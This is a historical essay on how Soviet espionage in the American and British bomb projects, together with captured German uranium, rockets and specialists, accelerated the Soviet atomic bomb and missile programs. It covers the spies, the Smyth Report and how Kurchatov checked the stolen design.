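# How Espionage and Captured German Technology Sped Up the Soviet Atomic Bomb and Missile Programs

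## What the Soviet Union set out to build, and what it started with

Between 1942 and 1957 the Soviet Union developed an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. It tested the first atomic bomb, RDS-1, on 29 August 1949 and first flew the intercontinental missile, the R-7, in 1957. Agents inside the American and British bomb projects helped by passing documents to Moscow, and the occupation of eastern Germany brought in uranium, rockets, equipment and engineers.

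The United States had its first atomic bombs six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001, *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. American policy had assumed this would take about a decade, according to the foreword to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a US Air Force Academy study. Historians and veterans of the program still disagree about how much of the speed came from outside help and how much from what the country already had.

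### Fission, fissile material and missiles

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three neutrons. If at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A reactor keeps this reaction at a steady rate, while in a bomb it grows until it blows the material apart.

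Natural uranium cannot explode in this way. Only 0.71 percent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and cannot sustain a chain reaction. One of the two ways around this is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Enrichment is slow and expensive because the two kinds of uranium are the same chemical element, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them, and their weights differ by only about one percent.

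The other way to get material for a bomb is to make plutonium in a reactor. A large enough pile of natural uranium will sustain a chain reaction if a "moderator", such as very pure graphite or heavy water, slows the neutrons down. Some of the uranium-238 then captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can itself sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it, but the used fuel is so radioactive that they need a specialized plant. A reactor built to make plutonium is called a production reactor, and uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are called fissile materials.

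An implosion bomb sets off its fissile core by compressing it with conventional explosives. The United States tested one in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped another on Nagasaki that August. RDS-1 followed the American design closely.

A ballistic missile is a rocket whose engine fires only in the first part of the flight. The missile then coasts along an arc under gravity, and its range depends on its speed when the engine stops. The German V-2 (also known as the A-4), which burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, had a range of about 300 kilometers. A missile needed a range of about 8,000 kilometers to hit the United States from Soviet territory.

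### Soviet physics before the war

Three institutes in Leningrad did much of the early work. The Radium Institute, founded in 1922, specialized in radioactive ores and radiochemistry, the chemistry of radioactive substances. In its first year, its chemists extracted radium from domestic ore. Their skill in radiochemistry mattered later because it was needed to separate plutonium from reactor fuel. At the Leningrad Physical-Technical Institute, the director, Abram Ioffe, opened a nuclear department in the winter of 1932–33 and soon handed it to Igor Kurchatov, then about thirty. The Institute of Chemical Physics studied explosions and chemical chain reactions, which gave two of its members, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, a good background for working out nuclear ones. A fourth center developed in Kharkov, in Ukraine.

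The Radium Institute also had one of the first cyclotrons in Europe, a machine that accelerates charged particles with electric and magnetic fields so that physicists can fire them at nuclei. Shamberg writes that it was producing a strong beam in 1937, while *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a documentary history that draws on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, dates its start to 1938. Kurchatov's own institute then set out to build a larger one and finished construction on 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded.

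News of fission reached Soviet physicists early in 1939. At a conference in Kharkov that November, Georgy Flyorov and Lev Rusinov reported the average number of neutrons each uranium fission releases, and Khariton and Zeldovich presented calculations of what a chain reaction would require. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without absorbing a neutron. Kurchatov made them repeat the measurement at night in a Moscow metro station, deep enough underground to rule out cosmic rays as the cause.

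By November 1940 Kurchatov could tell his colleagues that a chain reaction was possible in principle. He saw two routes to it: natural uranium with heavy water, or enriched uranium with ordinary water or perhaps another light substance such as carbon. He did not include natural uranium with graphite, the combination that both the American and the Soviet programs later used to make plutonium.

In October 1940 two Kharkov physicists, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, filed a secret application for an atomic bomb as an invention. Their scheme would not have worked, but the reviewers rejected it because they doubted that a nuclear explosion was possible at all. One reviewer was Vitaly Khlopin, who headed the Radium Institute and chaired the Academy's new Uranium Commission.

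*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) ranks pre-war Soviet nuclear research with that of the best laboratories in the world. It quotes Petrzhak's later opinion that, but for the war, his colleagues might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942. But the paper comes from the institute that Kurchatov founded, and Petrzhak's estimate leaves out industry. A reactor takes tons of very pure uranium and hundreds of tons of very pure graphite, and no Soviet plant made either. *Атомная эра* gives a more modest assessment, which seems more accurate. It says that Soviet physicists had come close to the forefront of the field, if not reached it, with about a hundred researchers, most of them in five centers. The country had people who could understand a bomb project and check its physics, but it lacked the factories to carry one out.

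### Flyorov's letters and Laboratory No. 2

The invasion stopped nearly all of this work. The Leningrad institutes moved to Kazan and left the working cyclotron behind. Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines. When Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy in May 1942 whether anyone could put nuclear energy to practical use, Khlopin replied that a military application was very unlikely during the war.

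Flyorov, a 28-year-old on an air force training course, disagreed. He had noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and he took this as a sign of secret weapons work. In late 1941 he won permission to travel to Kazan to argue for a bomb at his old institute, where Ioffe and the others listened with some reserve. In the spring and summer of 1942 he wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of applying science to the war, then to Stalin and Stalin's secretary.

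According to *Атомная эра*, Kaftanov recalled that Flyorov's letter and material from military intelligence prompted him to approach Ioffe. The two men signed a short letter to the State Defense Committee, Stalin's war cabinet. Their letter became the basis of the order of 28 September 1942 that restarted uranium research. Flyorov's persistence therefore mattered, but the popular version, in which Stalin reads his letter and orders a bomb, leaves out Kaftanov's role and the intelligence material.

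The order required the Academy only to resume research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. In February 1943 the government put Kurchatov, then 40, in charge of the science, and in April the Academy formally founded his new institute in Moscow under the deliberately uninformative name Laboratory No. 2. Kovalchuk and colleagues report that he started with one gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, some steel and other metals, two lathes, 30,000 rubles, ten apartments and 500 square meters of floor space. In January 1944 the institute had about 100 staff, including support workers.

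Kurchatov knew how far this fell short. In July 1943 he asked the government to accumulate 100 tons of uranium over the next two years. A new cyclotron, built partly from equipment his colleagues brought out of Leningrad, started up on 25 September 1944 and began to produce traces of plutonium for study. Four days later he wrote to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the NKVD, the ministry that ran the secret police and the prison camps. He called progress "completely unsatisfactory" and said the worst gaps were in raw materials and in separating uranium.

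### August 1945 and the two crash programs

Beria took over the uranium work on 3 December 1944. Lev Ryabev, a later minister of the nuclear industry, called that month the turning point of the project. *Атомная эра* finds that the pace picked up only somewhat then and that the leap came after Hiroshima. Staffing figures support the later date. Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at the Russian weapons center in Sarov, counts only about 140 physicists working on nuclear questions in the whole country at the end of 1945, and just over 100 people working on radiochemistry. He compares them with some 1,200 specialists in the American project.

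The Second World War had killed 27 million Soviet citizens and, by the official Soviet count, wrecked about 1,700 towns and nearly 32,000 industrial enterprises. But it had also left the country with large armaments plants in the Urals, out of German reach, and managers used to building factories quickly.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the State Defense Committee created a Special Committee under Beria to direct all work on atomic energy. The Nuclear Museum calls the project that followed "an all-out crash program". It had priority for people, money and materials so that it could finish as early as possible. Boris Vannikov, the wartime minister for ammunition, ran it from day to day as head of a new agency, the First Main Directorate.

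The Special Committee had no formal power to issue binding decisions, so it met two or three times a month to draft them. According to Chernyshev, Stalin then signed the drafts as resolutions of the Council of Ministers, often within a week, and every ministry had to obey. Kurchatov sat on the Committee, and by one later reading of its minutes, he would explain what the work needed and Beria would turn that into state orders. Pyotr Kapitsa, the only other scientist on the Committee, objected to how Beria ran it. He was off the Committee by the end of 1945 and lost his own institute in 1946.

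Stalin met Kurchatov on 25 January 1946. According to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov, lead scientist* (1946), Stalin dismissed small-scale work as a waste of time, asked for work "broadly, on a Russian scale" and promised the utmost assistance. By 1951 the project employed 63,208 people.

Urgency also changed the order of work. Planners normally wait for an experiment to succeed before building the factory that depends on it, but the Soviet government chose a site in the Urals for the plutonium works in December 1945, a year before any Soviet reactor had run. Even so, the first schedule, which called for a bomb test in 1947, was too optimistic, and the leadership had to postpone the test, apparently without punishing anyone.

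On 13 May 1946 a second decree gave rockets the kind of priority that the August 1945 decree had given the bomb. It declared rocket weapons a state task of the highest importance, required all ministries to put orders for them first, and set up another special committee, under the senior party official Georgy Malenkov. The Ministry of Armaments was made responsible for liquid-fuelled ballistic missiles and founded a research institute near Moscow, NII-88, to develop them. The first assignment was to copy the V-2 in Soviet materials, and the copy became the R-1. Soviet teams in Germany were already rebuilding captured V-2s to learn how to make them.

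### The critical path and the four kinds of help

Help makes a project finish earlier only if it shortens the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. Suppose several people cook a dinner together, and the chicken takes 90 minutes, the potatoes 50 and the salad 15. The meal is ready after 90 minutes. If a neighbor brings a finished salad, someone has 15 minutes less work, but dinner is no earlier. Bringing a cooked chicken instead saves 90 minutes of cooking, but dinner is ready only 40 minutes earlier because the potatoes still take 50.

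A bomb program has at least two long chains of work. In one, physicists and engineers design the weapon and test its parts. In the other, miners find uranium, factories purify it, reactors turn some of it into plutonium, and chemists extract the plutonium. The bomb cannot be tested until both chains are finished. A stolen design that saves the physicists two years may therefore bring the test forward by two years, a few months, or not at all. Chernyshev argues that an earlier decision to speed up the project would hardly have produced an earlier bomb, because the country did not have the uranium before August 1945.

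Outside help reached the two programs as documents, materials, hardware and people. The documents were mostly reports from spies in the American and British projects, along with captured German technical papers. The chief material was uranium from Germany. The hardware consisted of V-2 rockets and their parts, machine tools and laboratory instruments. The people were German scientists, engineers and technicians, some of whom volunteered, though many did not. They brought tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice rather than from documents.

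Russian official histories have never been quite consistent about this help. Chernyshev opens his article by praising a country that succeeded in "complete isolation from the outside world and without any assistance", but he also calls intelligence material paramount to the project up to 1945 and counts 250 German specialists who took part.

### Dates of the two programs, 1942–1957

The first Soviet reactor, the experimental F-1 in Moscow, started up on 25 December 1946, although some published accounts give 25 October. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work from the records of the institute that built it, Kurchatov's team spent August to November assembling and dismantling four trial models, and began building the reactor itself only on 15 November. The builders laid the 62nd and last layer at two in the afternoon on 25 December, and the chain reaction began at six that evening.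 The papers in *Атомная эра* also support the December date, showing that Kurchatov and two colleagues had prepared a long progress report for Stalin two days before the start-up.

| Date | Atomic and hydrogen bombs | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1942 | Order to resume uranium research | |
| February–April 1943 | Kurchatov takes charge; Laboratory No. 2 opens | |
| 3 December 1944 | Beria takes over the uranium work | |
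| 20 August 1945 | Special Committee under Beria | Soviet teams already at work on V-2s in Germany |
| 9 April 1946 | Decree founding KB-11, the bomb design bureau | |
| 13 May 1946 | | Missile decree |
| October 1946 | | Forced transfer of German rocket specialists to the Soviet Union |
| 25 December 1946 | First reactor, F-1, starts | |
| 18 October 1947 | | First V-2 launch on Soviet soil |
| June 1948 | First production reactor starts and reaches full power | |
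| 10 October 1948 | | First successful flight of the R-1 |
| 29 August 1949 | Test of RDS-1 | |
| November 1950 | | R-1 enters service |
| September 1951 | Test of RDS-2, an improved bomb of Soviet design | |
| 12 August 1953 | Test of RDS-6s, the first Soviet thermonuclear device | |
| 20 May 1954 | | Decree ordering the R-7 |
| 22 November 1955 | Test of RDS-37, the basis of later Soviet hydrogen bombs | |
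| 2 February 1956 | Live nuclear warhead flown on an R-5M missile | The same test |
| 15 May 1957 | | First R-7 launch, a failure |
| 21 August 1957 | | First R-7 flight over intercontinental range |
| 4 October 1957 | | An R-7 puts Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit |

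## What Soviet spies delivered about the bomb, and when

Documents were the first outside help to reach the Soviet program. They began to arrive in the autumn of 1941, more than three years before the Red Army could bring anything back from Germany. The documents were collected by two rival services, the GRU, which was the intelligence arm of the General Staff, and the foreign branch of the NKVD, which changed its name so often that historians usually call it the KGB. The two services told each other little. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, an American historian of espionage, describes KGB officers who courted Clarence Hiskey, a communist chemist on the American project, for several years without understanding that he kept brushing them off because he was already working for the GRU.

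Historians know far more about the KGB's spies than the GRU's. For the KGB, they have trial records, notes that former officer Alexander Vassiliev took from its archive, and wartime cables that American codebreakers decrypted in the Venona project. They have very little for the GRU. They have also never identified the people behind some of the cover names in the cables, so nobody can say who supplied some of the best material.

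### The British report of 1941

In 1940 the British government asked six physicists, the MAUD committee, to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible. They reported in July 1941 that it was, that it would need highly enriched uranium, and that the work would take two to three years. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the report reached Moscow in October 1941.

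The probable source was John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised the British work. Holloway called him "almost certainly" the source in his book, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books. By 2018 Holloway had dropped the qualification.

*The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (Zhang, 2023) lists what the NKVD learned that autumn, based on Soviet documents published since the late 1990s. The NKVD's reports covered the British committee's meetings, its estimate of the bomb's power, the production of three kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, and the decision to start work on a factory at once. Uranium hexafluoride is the gas used in gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method the British preferred. Pumps push the gas through a barrier full of tiny holes. The lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, get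 through slightly more often, so the plant repeats the step many times.

This was a plan for a uranium-235 bomb, and nobody had yet built a plant or tested a weapon. Moscow learned only at the end of 1942 that plutonium could be used in a bomb.

### Kurchatov reads the file

On 27 November 1942 Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, who then oversaw the uranium work, gave Kurchatov the intelligence to read. In his first assessment, written the same day, Kurchatov concluded that the Soviet Union was behind Britain and America in every part of uranium research. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Kurchatov also recognized that very good physicists had written the MAUD report, and found the bomb more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

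Kurchatov's more important assessments date from March 1943. He addressed them to Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy premier who supervised the work with Kaftanov. The archive copies are dated 7 and 22 March, but Zhang argues from a cross-reference that Kurchatov had finished the one dated 22 March before he wrote the one dated 7 March. The assessments changed two parts of the program.

Soviet physicists were considering several ways to enrich uranium, including the centrifuge and thermal diffusion, which uses a temperature difference. According to the British material, gaseous diffusion was preferable, and Kurchatov accepted that judgment. He put Isaak Kikoin in charge of the method, and in July he wrote that, like the British and American physicists, he found it the most promising way to make uranium-235 in quantity. The details in the file let his team skip the early experiments.

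The other change, in how Soviet physicists viewed uranium-238, mattered more for the first bomb. They had regarded it as useless for an explosive, but the reports described how it turns into plutonium in a reactor. Kurchatov explained to Pervukhin that a bomb therefore might not need enrichment at all. Kurchatov asked for more information, and in April the NKVD collected further material on plutonium while he checked the figures with his own calculations.

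The intelligence also supplied an option missing from Kurchatov's 1940 list, natural uranium with graphite. In the first half of 1943 Moscow learned that American scientists had obtained a chain reaction with very pure graphite and purified uranium, and that a reactor of this type was already running in Chicago. In his report of 30 July, less than a year after the order to resume research, Kurchatov set out six reactor and bomb schemes that deserved serious study, and graphite and heavy water became the top priorities in the reactor work.

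Kurchatov told Pervukhin that espionage had made it possible "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", according to the Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). He had assessed 237 documents on plutonium and enriched uranium by mid-1943, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

Most of this American news probably came through Britain. The two countries had partly merged their projects, and the KGB had good sources in London while its attempts to recruit scientists in the United States were still failing. The file also contained mistakes. According to Zhang's summary, material from January 1943 described an American diffusion plant that made a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. No such plant existed; work on the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began later that year. More importantly, the file contained no workable bomb design.

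### The reactor papers of 1944

During 1944 the focus of the intelligence shifted from what was possible to how to build a bomb. In January, the KGB mentioned in a letter that Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist, had made several grams of uranium-235 with electromagnets, which bend the paths of heavier and lighter atoms by slightly different amounts. The Soviets had not been working on this method. By July, Kurchatov had learned enough about it to rank it first among the theoretical problems for deeper study.

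In June and July the GRU delivered two sets of papers that are easy to overlook because they are not linked to a famous spy. One set held calculations, test records, precise equipment drawings, data on control instruments and production instructions from companies that had worked on the Chicago reactor. It also contained what Zhang calls a "secret handbook" of the key physical constants for a uranium-graphite reactor. Soviet specialists could see from these papers that American graphite and uranium metal were considerably better than theirs. Zhang does not name the source.

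Kovalchuk and colleagues show from the institute's archive that Kurchatov spent September 1944 on another 3,000 pages of text before complaining to Beria on the 29th. He told Beria that the foreign effort was an unprecedented concentration of scientific and engineering resources.

The KGB gained its first productive American source, the civil engineer Russell McNutt, in the same year. Julius Rosenberg, the head of a large industrial spy ring in New York, had urged him to take a job at Kellex, the firm designing the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. McNutt supplied plant designs but had no part in designing the bomb. His handlers wanted him to move to Tennessee, where he would have seen more, but he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and refused to leave.

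### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

Klaus Fuchs, a German theoretical physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, gave the Soviets more than any other spy. He volunteered to spy for them soon after he joined the British bomb project. According to Zhang, he warned Moscow about the American program at the end of 1941. Haynes, speaking from memory, dates his recruitment to 1943, but the usual date is 1941.

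Fuchs moved to the United States with a British team in late 1943 and worked in New York on gaseous diffusion. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by congressional staff, found that he was one of only three Britons with complete access to that work. He began meeting Harry Gold, an American chemist and KGB courier, in February 1944. In August Fuchs left for Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and for some months the KGB did not know where he was. Gold found him again through Fuchs's sister in early 1945.

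At Los Alamos, Fuchs worked on the plutonium bomb in the theoretical division. In June 1945 he handed over a detailed description and a sketch of it. The most valuable part was the implosion method. Soviet physicists had been studying a simpler "gun" design, which shoots one piece of fissile material into another, but reactor plutonium does not work in a gun. Without implosion, the plutonium route Kurchatov had chosen in 1943 would have produced a material he could not use. Fuchs also reported the planned date of the first American test and the intention to use the bomb against Japan. After the war he kept passing material from Britain, including early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

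Fuchs had less to offer on plutonium production. According to the congressional study, his special knowledge of production concerned uranium-235, while the Soviet Union needed reactors to make plutonium. His contribution is the best established of any spy's, because he confessed in early 1950 and decrypted cables and KGB records support the main points. Haynes cautions that the confession was incomplete, especially about his later spying in Britain.

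Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist who also worked on the plutonium bomb, sought out Soviet intelligence while on leave in New York in October 1944. His former college roommate made the first trip to New Mexico to collect his papers, which included a description of the implosion bomb and, by May 1945, notes on ways of separating uranium. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the government never charged him because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking. The congressional study's list of proven atomic spies that April did not include him. The case against him became public only with the release of the Venona cables in the 1990s, and Vassiliev's notes have since confirmed it.

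David Greenglass, Julius Rosenberg's brother-in-law, was a machinist whom the Army happened to assign to Los Alamos. He made molds for the explosive parts of the implosion bomb. By his own testimony, he gave Gold sketches and written descriptions of this work, lists of scientists and possible recruits, and later a diagram of the bomb with an explanation. He had left engineering school without a degree and could not provide theory or measurements. He pleaded guilty and almost certainly passed on technical material. His evidence against his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, is more doubtful because he later retracted part of it.

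The KGB was short of couriers in 1945, so it sent Gold to meet both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip. Sharing a courier eventually exposed the network to the public, because Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, and Gold's confession led it to Greenglass and then to the Rosenbergs.

### Two accounts of one bomb

A design from a single spy is hard to trust because he may misremember details, exaggerate what he knows, or be working for the other side. Haynes makes this point about Los Alamos, where Moscow had three spies with different jobs on the same device: a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist.

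A second account greatly reduces the risk of being misled by an informant's mistakes. If two honest informants each get one detail in ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same detail only one time in a hundred, and even then they will rarely make the same mistake. Kurchatov could therefore be fairly confident that the details on which Fuchs and Hall agreed were what Los Alamos believed, and he knew to investigate those on which they differed. Fuchs and Hall suited this purpose because neither knew that the other was a spy.

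The agreement between the two spies' reports could not rule out an error shared by everyone at Los Alamos, or a deception operation that controlled both men. The American test in July 1945 and the bombing of Nagasaki in August removed most of that worry, though Soviet physicists still checked the design piece by piece.

*Spies* (2009), by Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Vassiliev, estimates that Soviet spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project. That much material could include details of pumps, instruments and processes as well as the main ideas.

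### Nunn May, Koval, Seborer and the doubtful names

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Montreal, made three visits to the Chicago laboratory behind the American reactors. Shortly before the war ended, he gave a GRU officer a written survey of the atomic work he knew about, along with tiny samples of uranium. According to the congressional study, the samples were of uranium-235 and uranium-233, another isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and the written information was far more useful than the samples. Zhang gives the weight of the uranium-233 as 162 micrograms. May understood some of the problems engineers had solved in the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, but had only scattered facts about Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. A Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa in September 1945 exposed him. He confessed, and a British court sentenced him to ten years.

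George Koval's case is much less clear. He was born in America, moved to the Soviet Union with his communist parents, took an engineering degree in Moscow and returned as a GRU agent. The US Army then drafted him and, by chance, assigned him to the bomb project, where he worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Ohio. The wider public learned of him in 2007, when the Russian government honored him. He was certainly an agent inside the project, but it is not certain what he sent, and Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that he was unsure how much of the story is reliable.

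Oscar Seborer, an army technician, is the most recently identified Soviet spy at Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes named him in 2019 as a fourth spy there, mainly from FBI files. He left the United States in the early 1950s and settled in Moscow. His role as a source is well supported, but historians have not seen the documents he passed, so they cannot credit him with any particular advance.

The congressional study ranked Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, second to Fuchs, though it had no proof that he had spied. It argued in part that Moscow would have had a broad gap in its knowledge of reactors unless somebody like him had filled it. The GRU deliveries of 1944 weaken that argument because they included detailed reactor data and can be explained without him.

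Pavel Sudoplatov, a retired Soviet spymaster, claimed in his 1994 memoirs that Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard had knowingly helped. There is even less evidence for this claim, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* refuted it within months, according to the Nuclear Museum. The KGB's own cables suggest that Oppenheimer did not help. Its officers pursued him from 1941 to 1945, and the New York station finally told Moscow that he had become hostile.

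### The Smyth Report

Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government published a history of the project. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, described the methods of separating uranium and the production of plutonium in reactors. It also revealed how much money, industry and labor the project had used. A careful reader could infer which methods had worked and, from what Smyth omitted, which probably had not. He left out implosion and much of the practical detail engineers would have needed to copy the plants.

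General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, approved the release for security reasons. Tens of thousands of people had worked for him, reporters were asking questions, and he expected leaks. An official account would make clear what people could and could not discuss. He also thought that a competent rival would soon work out most of its contents anyway.

Groves's critics thought he had given away too much. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin attributes the dispute to different ideas of what a secret is. Groves wanted to protect the most advanced technical details, while his critics worried that knowing even the general outline would save a rival time. Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong" in the late 1940s, but notes that neither side yet knew how much the KGB had taken.

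The course of the Soviet program supports him. Stalin had chosen to follow the American path because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable, and the Smyth Report described that path. The report mainly confirmed what Kurchatov had already read in thousands of pages of secret intelligence, but it was more useful to the rest of the program. Gordin describes it as a checklist for isotope separation and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers who were new to the subject. Because the report was published, they could read it even though they could not be shown the intelligence file.

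American officials thought they could safely publish it because the industrial work would be so difficult. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* interprets the release as a sign that they expected Soviet plants to need at least ten years to produce the material for a bomb.

By kind, the help in documents up to the end of 1945 looks like this:

| Kind | What arrived | Main known sources | What the Soviet side still lacked |
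|---|---|---|---|
| Which route to take | Feasibility of a uranium-235 bomb (1941); plutonium from a graphite reactor, and gaseous diffusion (1942–43); electromagnetic separation (1944) | Cairncross, other sources in Britain, the Smyth Report | Proof that a bomb would work, until July 1945 |
| Plant engineering | Diffusion theory and plant designs; reactor drawings and production instructions (1944–45) | Fuchs, McNutt, Nunn May, an unnamed GRU source | Pure materials and people with practice in running such plants |
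| Measured data | Constants for graphite reactors (1944); properties of uranium-235 and plutonium (1944–45); uranium samples (1945) | An unnamed GRU source, sources at Los Alamos, Nunn May | Enough material to repeat the measurements |
| Bomb design | Implosion and descriptions of the plutonium bomb (by mid-1945) | Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass | Plutonium |

### Why Moscow did so little before Hiroshima

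The Soviets had much of this intelligence before August 1945, but it had surprisingly little effect on the size of their program. In May 1945, two months before the American test, Beria and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people, including support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that this was still essentially laboratory work.

Beria's distrust did damage from the start. In the autumn of 1941 an NKVD official, V. A. Kravchenko, summarized the British decision for him and proposed a commission of leading physicists to consider it. Beria did not pursue the proposal. Zhang says he feared causing trouble with Britain, a new ally. A KGB officer quoted in the Carnegie Quarterly recalled instead that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to lure the country into "huge expenditures of resources and effort" on work without a future. Beria also thought the material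 from Cairncross and his fellow spies was too good to be true.

In March 1942 Beria had a report drawn up for Stalin that recommended a scientific advisory body, but he did not send it until 6 October, eight days after Stalin had signed the order to resume uranium research. Stalin's decision owed more to Kaftanov, who had obtained a German officer's notebook with atomic calculations from the GRU, than to the much better British file. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Beria treated the intelligence "with the utmost care", which is hard to reconcile with these dates.

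The suspicion that the papers were a deception was reasonable, since an enemy who wanted to waste Soviet resources could hardly have chosen a better subject than an enormous factory for an unproven weapon. But Soviet officials could easily have tested it by letting a nuclear physicist read the papers. When Molotov finally showed them to Kurchatov, he assessed them in a day.

Secrecy kept Soviet physicists from testing the reports for about a year. Until October 1942 the reports circulated almost entirely inside the intelligence services. In May 1942 the Academy, while discouraging the GRU, admitted that it had no information on nuclear physics abroad, although both the GRU and the NKVD did. Even after the restart, Kurchatov at first had to keep the file to himself. He presented its ideas to his colleagues as his own suggestions, and they investigated them without knowing their source. Later,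 with Pervukhin's permission, he could show papers to the heads of particular fields, such as Kikoin and Khariton.

The war is the most obvious reason for the Soviet leaders' lack of urgency, and for 1941 and 1942 it may be a sufficient one. The British report arrived while German armies were driving on Moscow, and it described a weapon that was years away. The order of September 1942 came during the battle of Stalingrad. The war is a weaker explanation for 1945, when Stalin, Beria and Molotov still showed no urgency even though Fuchs had reported that the Americans were about to test a bomb and meant to use it. They had the facts but, according to the Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's findings, had not understood what the bomb would mean for relations between states.

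How much this neglect delayed the bomb depends on the uranium supply. The uranium shortage was partly a result of the same neglect, though Chernyshev, who doubts that an earlier decision would have produced an earlier bomb, treats the shortage as a given. Kurchatov already had the foreign reports when he requested uranium in July 1943. If the leadership had believed them, it could have started prospecting in earnest then. In August 1945 it still did not know where the uranium would come from.

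## How the stolen design was checked and copied

Soviet physicists had a description of the American plutonium bomb four years before they had a bomb of their own. Khariton, who led the design work, first saw sketches of it shortly before the test in New Mexico. He talked about them at 89 to the journalist Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*. One cross-section was particularly helpful, but it came without all the calculations behind it, so Khariton's team had to redo them to make sure the drawing was not disinformation.

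This kind of checking went on throughout the project, and most of the people doing it did not know they were checking anything.

### From secret papers to laboratory tasks

Beria controlled the incoming intelligence, and Kurchatov controlled what went out to the laboratories. Shamberg writes that from February 1943 Beria was Molotov's deputy for the uranium work, responsible for supplying the scientists with intelligence. Only Beria and Kurchatov had access to all of it, according to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), in which Gordin and four other historians discuss his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*. The heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see some of the papers, but they had to sign an affidavit promising not to spread what they had read, as Gordin said in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010).

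Everyone else still received the information as Kurchatov's own ideas. Suppose a report from Los Alamos gave some property of plutonium as 100 units. Kurchatov would keep the number to himself and ask a laboratory to measure the property. He might also ask a second laboratory that did not know about the first. If the answers were 98 and 103, he could trust both the report and his own people. If one answer was 140, he knew somebody had made a mistake and could order a new measurement, though he could not explain why he was suspicious.

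Scientists today sometimes hide the expected result from the people taking a measurement, because a physicist who knows the accepted answer tends to stop looking for errors once he gets close to it. Secrecy happened to give Kurchatov's teams the same protection, since they were not told the American results. It also slowed the work. A team could not start from the American result, and might spend weeks on an approach that Kurchatov already knew to be a dead end unless he found a pretext for stopping it.

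The secret was kept for four decades. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that Soviet physicists were shocked in the late 1980s to learn how much the spies had sent. They had thought the stories of espionage were American propaganda. Veterans who remembered working everything out for themselves were therefore mostly honest, but their memories are poor evidence of how much espionage helped the project.

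Gordin also says that Beria kept a separate group of Germans working on a bomb in case the Soviet team failed. Schweber and Wellerstein repeat this in their part of the discussion, but it is doubtful. In his Nuclear Museum interview, Holloway mentions a figure of about 200 Germans whom the Soviet Union took for such work, and says they worked on uranium enrichment and some other parts of the project. The best-known German groups separated isotopes or made uranium metal, and neither task involved designing a bomb. Khariton and his colleagues did suspect that a hidden team was waiting to replace them, but Khariton told Higgins that he never found out whether one existed.

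### The decision to copy

In the summer of 1945 the few physicists with access to the papers argued bitterly over how to use them. They were already working on their own bomb and did not want to put their effort into an American one. The explosions in New Mexico and Japan settled the matter for Khariton. The American plan had worked, and relations with the United States were getting worse. It made sense, he said, to "first build a bomb we already knew would work". Beria also insisted on this.

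Kapitsa was the most outspoken opponent. In November 1945, shortly before he left the Special Committee, he complained to Stalin that the project was "merely trying everything the Americans did, instead of finding our own way". He warned that the American way was very long and expensive, and compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa wanted a cheaper way to build a Soviet bomb and did not object to the bomb itself. He had a point about the cost, since the Americans had paid for several methods of making fissile material at once. But he had no tested alternative, and Stalin cared more about time than money.

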